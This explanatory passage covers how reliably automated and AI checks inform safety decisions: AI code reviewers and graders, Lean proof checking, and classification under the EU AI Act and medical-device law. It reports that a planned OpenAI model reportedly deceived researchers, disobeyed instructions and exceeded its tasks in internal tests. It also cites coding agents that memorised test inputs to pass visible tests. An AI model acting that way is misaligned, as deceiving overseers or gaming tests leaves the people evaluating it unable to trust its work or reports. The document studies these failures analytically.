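The threshold formula weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm, so it supports acting on a small probability when a miss would be far worse. If responding too late to a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as sending armed police to a false alarm, the police should go whenever the chance of a real gun is above about 0.1%. By that reasoning, a principal who can't reach anyone may be right to call the police about an alert that is probably false. But the chance of a real gun may be far lower once three trained reviewers have looked at the images and cancelled the alert.

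Schools may be able to respond quickly and still check alerts. The Kenwood review took about two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. If officers had set out at 7:04 p.m. and taken six minutes, the cancellation would have come about four minutes before they arrived. Sending them immediately and reviewing the alert while they were on the way would not have delayed them if the gun had been real.

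This arrangement depends even more on the cancellation reaching the officers. *Omnilert*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also proposes telling officers when a call began with an AI alert, and requiring the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The status check would have to let dispatchers send officers while a review is still under way, or it would bring back the delay.

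Officers can also start with steps that are easy to undo. If the alert is false, driving towards a school or watching an entrance does little harm, but pointing guns at teenagers can do a lot. Officers who know that an alert is unconfirmed can look for the weapon themselves before drawing their guns, unless they see an immediate threat.

Urgency is a much weaker excuse for most of the face-recognition arrests. The investigator in Dillon's case applied for a warrant more than seven months after receiving the match, which left plenty of time to check whether a man from Fort Myers could have been a regular customer 300 miles away.

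## AI that checks software and the output of other AI systems

Software teams now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to review code, write tests, compare programs with their requirements and grade other models' answers. A team that writes code with AI may produce more in a day than its engineers can read, so it has a strong reason to let another AI do the checking.

### Reviewing code

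In the simplest kind of review, a model reads a written requirement and a program, then judges whether the program meets the requirement without running it. Accepting a faulty program is a miss, and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models rejected many correct Python programs, and rejected more when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix.

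Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models, added Java programs and found far fewer false alarms. Some of the apparent errors came from a faulty answer key. For one set of programs, the original code defined the tests but never ran them, so 252 faulty programs were marked correct. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that a first audit had judged correct. Correcting the labels lowered the false-alarm rate for verdicts alone from 10.6% to 3.7%. Farrag looked hardest at programs the models had rejected, and this verification bias probably makes the corrected rates a little too favourable to the models.

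*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on Verilog, a language engineers use to describe the circuits on a chip. Each of 114 designs had a correct and a faulty version, and the model saw one version at a time. The ranges in the table cover reviews with and without an explanation and a fix.

| Study | Models | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, Python | Average of five | 8–12% | 42–61% |
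| Farrag, Python and Java, corrected labels | Average of six | About 1% | 4–6% |
| Mahmud, Verilog | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Mahmud, Verilog | GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Mahmud, Verilog | Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 has a lower miss rate than Claude Haiku 5.5 but is a much worse reviewer, because it gets that rate by rejecting more than half of the correct designs. As in the weld example, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common faults are. At the rates Farrag measured for reviews with explanations and fixes, about two-thirds of flags would be correct if 10 programs in 100 were faulty, but only about one in seven if 1 in 100 was.

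The low miss rates may not hold for safety-critical software, which is much larger than these test programs. The models also missed more of the faults that code-writing AI had made than of those a program had inserted by changing a single operation (28 of 504 versus 9 of 504, on the 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds). Asking the same model again didn't help. When three models reviewed every design five times, each gave the same verdict all five times in 93–94% of cases, so most of their errors were systematic.

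Automatically applying an AI reviewer's fixes would be risky. The fixes that Farrag's models proposed for faulty programs passed the tests in 93% of reviews. But when the models wrongly rejected a program labelled correct and proposed a change, in 17.5% of cases the changed program failed its tests or didn't run.

Companies also use language models to filter the warnings from static analysers, which raise many false alarms. If nobody reads the discarded warnings, the model replaces a human check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, a 2026 industrial study, reports 93–94% accuracy for the best method. That method's sensitivity was below the 90% the company expected, so the researchers concluded that people still needed to do some of the review.

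Accuracy on false warnings alone does not justify using a model to filter software warnings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a model correctly discarded 37 of 43 false warnings in an evaluation on real software. The sample contained no confirmed real defects, so a filter that discarded every warning would have scored 43 out of 43.

### Writing tests and checking requirements

When an AI writes both a program and its tests, it may leave the same things out of each. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, five times each, and write tests for them. They then measured how many of 46 planted faults the tests would catch.

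The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. A second copy of the same model, which started from the specification without seeing the builder's conversation, wrote tests that caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5, from a different company, caught 85.1% in that role. A fresh start therefore helped more than a different supplier did. However, the comparison used only one model from each company, so GPT-5.5 may have just been worse at this task.

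The better tests also had a cost. All 15 programs were correct, but the second copy's tests would have blocked 8 of them. (The count was 14 until the researchers fixed an error in their own test software.) Only 0.7% of the tests were really wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. If a set had 100 tests and each independently had a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong test would be

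1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

Models can also look for mistakes in the requirements themselves. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes a check on the wireless security of a public-safety vehicle system. The tool found a password rule whose example broke it, and recorded the contradiction instead of guessing what the engineers meant. The researchers didn't measure how many problems the tool missed, because finding them all by hand would have taken too much work.

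Requiring an AI checker to give a reasoned argument for each problem it reports can reduce false alarms. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), a model that only reported contradictions between rules produced 221 candidates, of which 3 were real. When it had to give a specific case, show that no response could satisfy both rules, and look for an exception elsewhere in the text, it produced 13 candidates, of which 5 were real.

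### What certification bodies accept

DO-178C, the aviation guidance, requires people who did not write the software to verify it, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Regulators have not yet settled how AI fits into this. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, treats AI tools much as the existing guidance treats other tools. An AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but an organisation that relies on unverified output for safety should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

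Language models are difficult to qualify. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a presentation from the software company Wind River, Charrier (2026) points out that qualification requires predictable behaviour, whereas AI results are probabilistic. Charrier concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists two documents that could help: the draft of ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026.

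Developers can already use an AI reviewer as an additional check, but replacing a human reviewer with one is much harder to justify.

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which nine developers at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO were given an assistant that could write, edit or verify code. They could verify any code, including their own, without waiting for the AI to decide that a check was necessary. They reported using verification more than the other two functions. Two weeks of self-reported use suggests that they found it convenient, but does not show that it caught important faults.

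### Proof checkers

A proof checker lets people use an AI's work without trusting the AI. In Lean, the best-known example, the user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. People can let an AI try thousands of bad proofs because Lean rejects any that contain an invalid step. They still have to trust the core program and the basic assumptions, and check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

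That last check can fail badly. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a valve closes whenever the gas concentration exceeds 20%, but the formal definition allows readings only up to 10%. Under that definition, no reading can exceed 20%, so the statement is true of every program, including one that never closes the valve. Lean would accept the proof even though it does nothing to make the plant safer.

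An example of this check comes from computer science. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of making each of a set of variables true or false so that a list of short conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes twice as long with each added variable. Under the hypothesis, no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth.

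The next day, Szeider published *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, which checks the Lean statement. The statement correctly expressed the intended result, but for a slower method than the one in OpenAI's paper. The slower method still avoids exponential growth, so the Lean proof is enough to refute the hypothesis. It doesn't establish the exact speed given in OpenAI's paper, which depends on the ordinary written proof.

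Szeider also calculated that the paper's method is no better than trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result matters for theory but won't make any existing program faster, which again shows the difference between verification and validation.

Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day, also with a proof in Lean. According to the company's paper, as reported in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Lean's check of the formal proof doesn't depend on that comparison, but Lean can't check whether the formal and printed versions match. Models of the same kind as the one that wrote the proof did that check.

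Developers can apply the same division of labour to safety-critical software. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), a language model drafts the code, engineers write the requirements, and conventional verification tools accept or reject the draft. These tools are a much stronger safeguard than review by a second model, but they cover only the properties that somebody has stated formally.

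### Models as graders

Nobody has a formal definition of a clear explanation or a deceptive answer, so developers often ask a language model to grade answers against written criteria. Its grade is a statistical judgement, and developers have to measure how often it is right.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, about as often as people agree with one another. Guessing between two equally common options would give 50% agreement, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

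How closely models agree with experts varies by task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites one study in which models agreed with experts when given the same instructions, and others in which models graded essays more harshly than people did and penalised minor errors that people discounted. Models can also score consistently without being accurate. In another study, two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

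Models tend to favour their own answers when grading, but a model may also score its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing the model's scores for its own answers with a trusted judgement of the same answers. If a model gives its answers an average of 8.5 out of 10 and trusted judges give them 7.5, the extra point is probably bias. An average of 8.4 from the judges would leave little sign of bias. Using a different model as the grader may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that graders also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly.

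Using several AI graders removes only the errors that differ between them. Research on more than 350 models, cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Graders can also measure the same wrong thing. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of how wordy an answer was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A short answer can still be wordy, so the models were probably measuring length more than wordiness.

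Agreement among many AI models can be misleading. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security flaw, even though some had been assigned to argue against the finding. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### From a test score to a release decision

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release it, because the model had fallen short of its safety standard. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

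To base a release decision on such tests, a company has to choose the test tasks, grade the model's behaviour and decide how much bad behaviour is too much. Errors in the grading can change the outcome. Suppose a company will release a model only if it is deceptive in at most 1% of tasks, and a grader marks 20 of 1,000 responses as deceptive. (These figures are invented.) If the grader catches 80% of deceptive responses and wrongly marks 1% of honest ones, the true rate r satisfies

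0.80r + 0.01(1 − r) = 0.02

so r is about 1.3%, and the company should hold the model back. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of honest responses, all 20 marks could be false alarms. To find out which case applies, people would have to read a sample of the responses, including unmarked ones.

OpenAI's decision shows that its tests could stop a planned release, which is the minimum requirement for a release test. The decision provides no evidence about what the tests miss, because a model that behaved badly only in situations they didn't cover would have passed.

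By November, OpenAI's coding agent was using a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by default, according to Farrag's session logs. Any developer who revises a model after a failed test has to ask whether the new version is better in general or only at the test. A pass is weaker evidence after repeated attempts, as it was for the supplier that submitted five versions to the 29-flaw test.

### Selecting and training for a high score

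The best score in a group usually overstates the quality of the item that earned it, because items with lucky errors are more likely to come first. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and measurement error, that the two are independent and normally distributed, and that they vary equally. If an item scores d points above average, its expected advantage in true quality is

d × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error) = d/2

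Only half of the apparent advantage, d, is real. Symmetry gives the same answer, because d is the sum of two independent, equally variable quantities and there is no reason to expect either to contribute more than the other.

Suppose a company tests 10 versions of a model. True quality averages 70 points, and both true quality and the error in the test scores have a standard deviation of 5. The best score will be about 81 on average, but the version that earned it will have a true quality of about 75. With 100 versions, the best score rises to about 88 and that version's true quality to about 79. Testing more versions finds a better one, but the overestimate grows from about 5 points to about 9.

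A pass mark has the same problem. If the company wants a true quality of at least 80, a version that scores exactly 80 has only about an 8% chance of being good enough. It would need to score 90 to have an even chance. If the test were more accurate, with half the standard deviation of error, 80% of the apparent advantage would be real instead of 50%.

Retesting the winner on new tasks corrects the overestimate if the errors on the two tests are independent, but it won't remove a bias that both tests share. If the same grader gives long answers higher scores, a model that writes long answers will do well on both tests.

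Training a model on the score can do more damage than using the score to choose between existing versions, because training can create new behaviour that exploits errors in the measure. If a grader gives long answers higher scores, a model trained on those scores can learn to write longer answers that are no more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

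Programming tests can become targets in the same way. Sion and April cite research in which coding agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, and some of their programs had memorised the test inputs. Sion and April did not see this in their own main experiment, where all 15 programs also passed the hidden tests. Precise specifications and small tasks may have made the problems easy enough to solve without gaming the tests.

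The AUMOVIO study shows that a measure can favour AI without any cheating. Zinovyeva and colleagues included their coding rules in the model's instructions, then scored the results with automatic checks for the same rules. The AI's C code scored better than code the company's engineers had written for real products. The researchers attributed the difference to what the checks reward rather than to better code. For example, an engineer might check an input once, before calling several functions, while a model repeats the check inside every function. Software that analyses one function at a time could give the engineer's code a lower score, even though both programs are equally safe.

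## Where law and regulators place the line

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and sets conditions for "high-risk" systems, which can include systems that make no decisions. Among other things, the supplier (called the "provider" in the Act) must manage risks, test accuracy, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it.

Article 6 of the Act gives two routes to high-risk status:

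- **Products, Article 6(1):** the AI is a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or is such a product itself, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. They cover lifts, pressure equipment, toys and medical devices, among other things.
- **Uses, Article 6(2):** the AI has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as selecting job applicants or serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity.

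### The amended definition of a safety component

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Lawmakers thought the original definition of a safety component was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if either of these is true:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
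- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

Both tests were already in the Act, but the original text didn't explain what a safety function was. The amendment also addresses quality control, which many factory cameras perform. Recital 7, in the explanatory introduction, excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations", and a new paragraph in Article 6 makes this exclusion binding. The next paragraph adds that any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies.

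Calling a check "quality control" therefore doesn't determine whether it has a safety purpose. The same department may use the same model of camera to check refrigerator doors for uneven paint and gas hoses for holes, but only the hose check has a safety purpose.

The wording leaves some doubt about how likely the harm must be. Recital 7 refers to AI that "could" have an adverse impact on safety, while the new paragraph refers to failures that "would" endanger safety. A missed hole in a hose might cause a fire only one time in a thousand, so a supplier could argue over which word applies.

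The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components and regulated products. Lawmakers postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

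If a supplier has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules start to apply, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) This gives suppliers a reason to leave an old model unchanged. Suppose a supplier learns in 2029 that its gas monitor misses a particular kind of leak. If retraining the model counts as a significant change, fixing the fault would mean bringing the whole system into compliance.

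### Monitoring as a safety function

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed official interpretation of these tests so far. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before lawmakers adopted the amendment, so it interprets the old definition. But it already treated a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks, and the amendment wrote that meaning into the law. Its guidance on monitoring should therefore still apply, although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

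According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, the May draft still appears to be the latest text.

Several of the safety functions on the Commission's list involve only measuring:

- detecting situations that may lead to physical harm;
- detecting that a part needs maintenance or inspection, if neglecting it could hurt someone;
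- supervising another system that performs a safety function.

The list also includes stopping a machine, as a separate example. An AI that only raises an alarm can have a safety function, just as a gas sensor is part of the safety function that closes the valve.

The draft also counts false negatives (misses), false alarms, late results and drift as failures. Endangering people means increasing a hazard, which includes leaving a product in an unsafe state. The danger must be more than theoretical, but it does not have to be likely.

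On the Commission's reading, each flaw that a crack detector misses could be a failure. Engineers who accepted a sensitivity of 95% would not normally say the detector had malfunctioned when it missed 5 flaws in 100. No detector finds everything, so on this reading almost any AI that looks for dangerous defects could meet the second test. Whether it is high-risk then depends on the remaining conditions, such as whether it is part of a regulated product.

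Suppliers have more control over the first test because they state what a system is for, in manuals, technical documents and advertising. The European Commission limits this control by looking at how the system is presented overall. A supplier can't avoid high-risk status by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if it promotes those uses in its sales materials. A monitor sold "for information only" could still have a safety purpose if the supplier advertises it as a way to prevent explosions.

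A customer can also make a tool high-risk by giving it a new purpose, and the customer then takes on the supplier's legal duties. Under the amendment, the original supplier must then hand over documentation and describe known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not make the system high-risk.

### A camera, a crack detector and a gas monitor

A camera that checks a pump's painted casing for scratches is not a safety component, because it has no safety purpose and a missed scratch hurts nobody. It would have a safety purpose if it inspected highly stressed metal parts, because a scratch there can grow into a crack.

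A gas monitor that commands a shutdown is a much clearer case, and the European Commission gives almost exactly this example of a safety component in equipment for explosive atmospheres. The monitor is high-risk if the equipment it belongs to requires outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves if they follow official standards, but on the Commission's reading, the monitor is still high-risk when they do. It would probably still be high-risk if it sounded an alarm instead of commanding a shutdown, since detecting danger is enough to make it a safety component.

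A crack detector in a factory that makes pressure vessels is harder to classify. Its purpose is to find dangerous flaws, and if it misses one, a vessel could burst. But Article 6(1) covers a safety component *of a product*, and the draft says that such a component must be, or be intended to be, part of the regulated product. The detector stays in the factory when the vessel goes to a customer, so it is not part of the vessel.

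Two arguments could still bring the detector under Article 6(1). The first is that the AI doesn't have to be built into the product, since the Commission includes software updates, add-ons and remote services. But those all have a continuing connection with the product, and the factory detector has none after the vessel leaves. A remote service that reads sensors fitted to the customer's vessel would be a much stronger candidate for Article 6(1).

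The second argument is that the detector is a component of the inspection machine, which may be a regulated product. The definition doesn't specify whose safety a failure must endanger, so a missed crack could count because it endangers the vessel's future users. The Commission's draft weighs against this reading, because it ties the danger to the hazards of the product that contains the AI. For an inspection machine, the obvious hazard is a moving arm that strikes a worker. For the argument to succeed, the machine would also have to require outside assessment.

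The table shows the likely results under Article 6(1).

| Tool | Has a safety purpose | A miss could endanger people | Part of a regulated product | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that checks paint | No | No | No | No |
| Factory crack detector | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Gas monitor that commands a shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the product requires outside assessment |
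| Gas monitor that only sounds an alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the product requires outside assessment |

An AI that determines which vessels leave the factory may therefore escape requirements that apply to an AI in a vessel's own pressure alarm. This is because Article 6(1) of the Act builds on product law, which already makes the manufacturer responsible for the finished vessel. The EU's Pressure Equipment Directive, for example, requires qualified people to carry out nondestructive tests on welds, and for the more hazardous categories a recognised outside organisation must approve those people. But if the inspector opens only the scans that the AI flags, a rule about the inspector's qualifications doesn't replace a rule about the AI.

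The amendment also moved machinery to a group of products that get their AI requirements from their own sector's law. A camera that stops a robot when someone enters its cell is a safety component, but its AI requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add those requirements to the regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

The same crack detector could be high-risk by the other route, Annex III, if a power company used it. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's recitals give monitoring water pressure as an example. A system that continuously monitors a power plant's pipes for leaks fits that description well. A detector that technicians use only during maintenance shutdowns protects the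 supply less directly, so its status is less certain.

Article 6(3) lets suppliers exempt an Annex III system if its task is minor enough to meet any one of four conditions. The European Commission stresses that these exemptions do not apply to the safety components and regulated products under Article 6(1). A supplier of a gas monitor for explosive atmospheres therefore can't exempt it by claiming that it only prepares a decision.

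| Condition | The Commission's example | A possible equivalent in weld inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Filing scans by weld number |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Finding a missing page in a signed inspection report |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing past decisions on who is eligible for a benefit | Noticing that night shifts reject fewer welds |
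| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a case | Finding the permitted crack length for a weld |

The conditions are much narrower than "measurement-only" suggests. The Commission considers that an AI does more than a narrow procedural task if it scores items, ranks them or labels them "useful" and "less useful", and more than a preparatory task if it evaluates a specific case. A crack detector that flags individual scans would fail both conditions, even if it never recommended a repair. This fits the evidence that marks and scores alone can influence people's decisions.

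An AI that rereads scans after the inspectors have finished has a better case, because the Commission accepts tools that flag errors in finished human work, a role close to that of an additional check. However, the AI must refine the human result, not replace it with a materially different one, and changing a weld's verdict from "accept" to "reject" is a material difference. A supplier might argue that the AI only prompts a second look and that the inspector changes the verdict, but the draft doesn't settle whether that would be enough.

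A supplier can't use the condition about past decisions, or any other exemption, if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Comparing rejection rates between shifts probably isn't profiling, but rating each inspector's reliability probably is. Such ratings could therefore make an otherwise exempt tool high-risk, even though they are the best way to find out which inspectors need help.

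The Commission says a supplier can't exempt a system from high-risk status "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The person's role matters only as evidence of what the AI does. If an inspector signs every report but opens only flagged scans, the AI is still evaluating the scans rather than doing clerical work. Suppliers can't avoid high-risk status by dividing the system into parts either. If one module measures echoes, another ranks the scans and their joint output materially influences the decision, the Commission would assess them together.

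Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It also requires that the people overseeing them be able to stay aware of automation bias, which few laws mention by name. Awareness alone is unlikely to reduce that bias much, judging by the experiments on warnings about mammogram software.

Suppliers also judge for themselves whether their products are exempt. A supplier must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. But if the system meets one of the conditions, nobody has to show separately that it is safe, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain. A tool that looks up the permitted crack length has a minor task, but if it returned the limit for the wrong alloy, inspectors could accept a dangerous weld.

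### When a score counts as a decision

Whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to an automated result depends on how people use the result. The article restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations can make such decisions only in certain cases, for example with the person's explicit consent, and normally have to offer human review.

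In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

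The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had reached the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know. The same gap exists when an inspection supplier knows how its tool sets a flag but the plant operator knows only that the flag appeared.

Of all these tests, SCHUFA's comes closest to measuring how much a result actually influences a decision. It could apply to a European insurer whose staff almost always followed a program like nH Predict when estimating patients' stays, even if the insurer's policy required humans to decide. But it protects only people who are the subject of a decision. A crack detector evaluates a weld, so Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the plant follows every flag and a missed crack later kills someone.

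"Draws strongly" is also hard to measure. In the weld example, suppose an inspector reads all 10,000 scans without seeing the AI's flags, misses 10% of the flawed welds and rejects 1% of the sound ones. If the inspector's errors are independent of the AI's, the two reach the same verdict on about 86 of the 100 flawed welds and 9,607 of the 9,900 sound ones:

(86 + 9,607) / 10,000 ≈ 97%

They agree on 97% of welds although neither has influenced the other. Most welds are sound, and both usually recognise a sound weld.

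The rejection rate for flagged welds is more informative. Working alone, the inspector would reject about 87 of the 293 welds that the AI flags, or 30%. If that rose to 90% when the inspector could see the flags, the flags would clearly be having a strong effect. The near-automatic refusals in the SCHUFA case are this kind of evidence, though a score that was nearly always right would produce the same pattern. A supplier may be unable to calculate this rate, because only its customers know what they decided. If customers come to rely more heavily on the score, its legal status can change without any change to the software.

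### Medical software

EU medical-device law puts software in a class according to the decisions it informs. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment falls into one of three classes:

| Harm that the decision may cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
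| Anything less | IIa |

Under EU medical device rules, software that monitors the body is normally in class IIa, but it moves to class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. An outside organisation must assess software in classes IIa, IIb and III. AI in these classes is therefore high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and the exemptions for minor tasks don't apply.

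Rule 11 does not treat software as harmless just because a doctor makes the decision. But it takes little account of how far the doctor depends on the software. ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, is in class IIb. By the rule's text alone, a program that only marks the same X-rays for a radiologist would be in the same class if the decisions were equally serious. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group partly accounts for this difference by distinguishing software that diagnoses from software that guides or informs a patient's care.

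The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence for the use it claims, and this requirement is a better safeguard than the device's risk class. For example, evidence that an AI helps as a third reader of mammograms wouldn't show that a hospital can safely drop the second reader.

In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, it must meet all four of these conditions:

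- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
- It lets them review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Under the first condition, a program that only outlines a suspicious area on a mammogram is a device, but one that recommends a drug from the patient's recorded test results may not be. This reverses the common idea that measuring is safer than recommending, but there is a good reason for it. A doctor can compare a recommendation with the records and a published guideline, but can't so easily check how a network interpreted millions of pixels.

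The Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally did not qualify for exclusion from device regulation. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is reasonable, because adding inappropriate options to a list would not protect anyone.

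The weakness of the US test is that someone who is able to review a recommendation may not do so, as the life-support simulation showed. The agency partly allows for this by treating software for urgent decisions as a device, because a doctor may have no time to check its output. But doctors can also have very little time for each case in routine work.

### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, grades AI by how work and authority are shared between the system and the person using it. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning has three main levels, with subdivisions:

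| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person acquire or analyse information |
| 1B | Helps a person decide what to do |
| 2 | Makes some decisions and carries them out, working with a person who keeps oversight |
| 3 | Decides and acts with little or no human oversight |

Level 1A covers analysing information and level 1B covers selecting an action, following the four stages of work that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described. In the icing experiment, the status display would be at level 1A and the command display at level 1B. The results support placing 1A below 1B, but also show that level 1A isn't harmless.

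EASA bases the evidence a developer needs on both the AI's level and the severity of a failure. An AI at level 1A whose error could contribute to a crash therefore faces stricter requirements than one that helps plan cabin cleaning. TR 5469 has no such grading for its Class II technology. The draft Annex 22 for medicines also considers both harm and the operator's role.

The level describes the role the developer intended. If a crew accepts every recommendation from a level 1B system for years, the system has much more authority in practice than its level suggests.

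### When people stop reading the unflagged items

An organisation may introduce an AI as an additional check, then stop having people examine the items it doesn't flag, so that it replaces the human check for those items. The legal tests differ greatly in how they treat this change.

| Test | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| AI Act, safety component | None, if the AI's purpose and the harm from a miss stay the same |
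| AI Act, exemption for improving completed human work | The exemption no longer applies, because no human work comes first |
| SCHUFA | The AI's result may become an automated decision, but only if it significantly affects a person |
| EU medical devices, Rule 11 | The class may stay the same, but the manufacturer needs evidence for the new use |
| US decision-support exemption | None for software that reads images, which is a device in either role |
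| EASA's levels | The level may rise, because the AI now settles some cases alone |

The factory crack detector is probably outside Article 6(1) and has no effect on anyone's personal data, so none of these tests would pick up the change. The plant's own procedures, its customers' contracts and the rules for pressure vessels would have to prevent the extra misses.

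## Ways to keep the measurement separate from the decision

Where the law leaves the use of an AI crack detector to the plant's own procedures, the plant can require inspectors to record a judgement before they see the AI's result. It can also choose what the screen displays, put someone independent in charge of the threshold for flagging a weld, audit the welds the AI doesn't flag, and measure how strongly the AI's results sway people. Audits give the most protection for their cost. Recording a judgement first is the most intuitive safeguard, but the evidence for it is mixed.

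### Recording a judgement first

If an inspector saves a first verdict before the AI's flags appear, the flags cannot affect that verdict. The software has to enforce this order. Readers in the mammogram experiment were told to examine the films before looking at the marks, but they still did badly on unmarked cancers.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if physicians use a language model before or after reaching their own diagnosis. In the study, 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases. One group could use the model from the start. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers. The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the other group 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On just the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group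 did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

Answering first had a different benefit because it recorded what each physician thought without help. Those first answers scored 75%, so seeing the AI's analysis added about 7 points. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the analysis and fell in 12. The physicians who saw the AI first gave no unaided answers, so their scores can't be compared this way.

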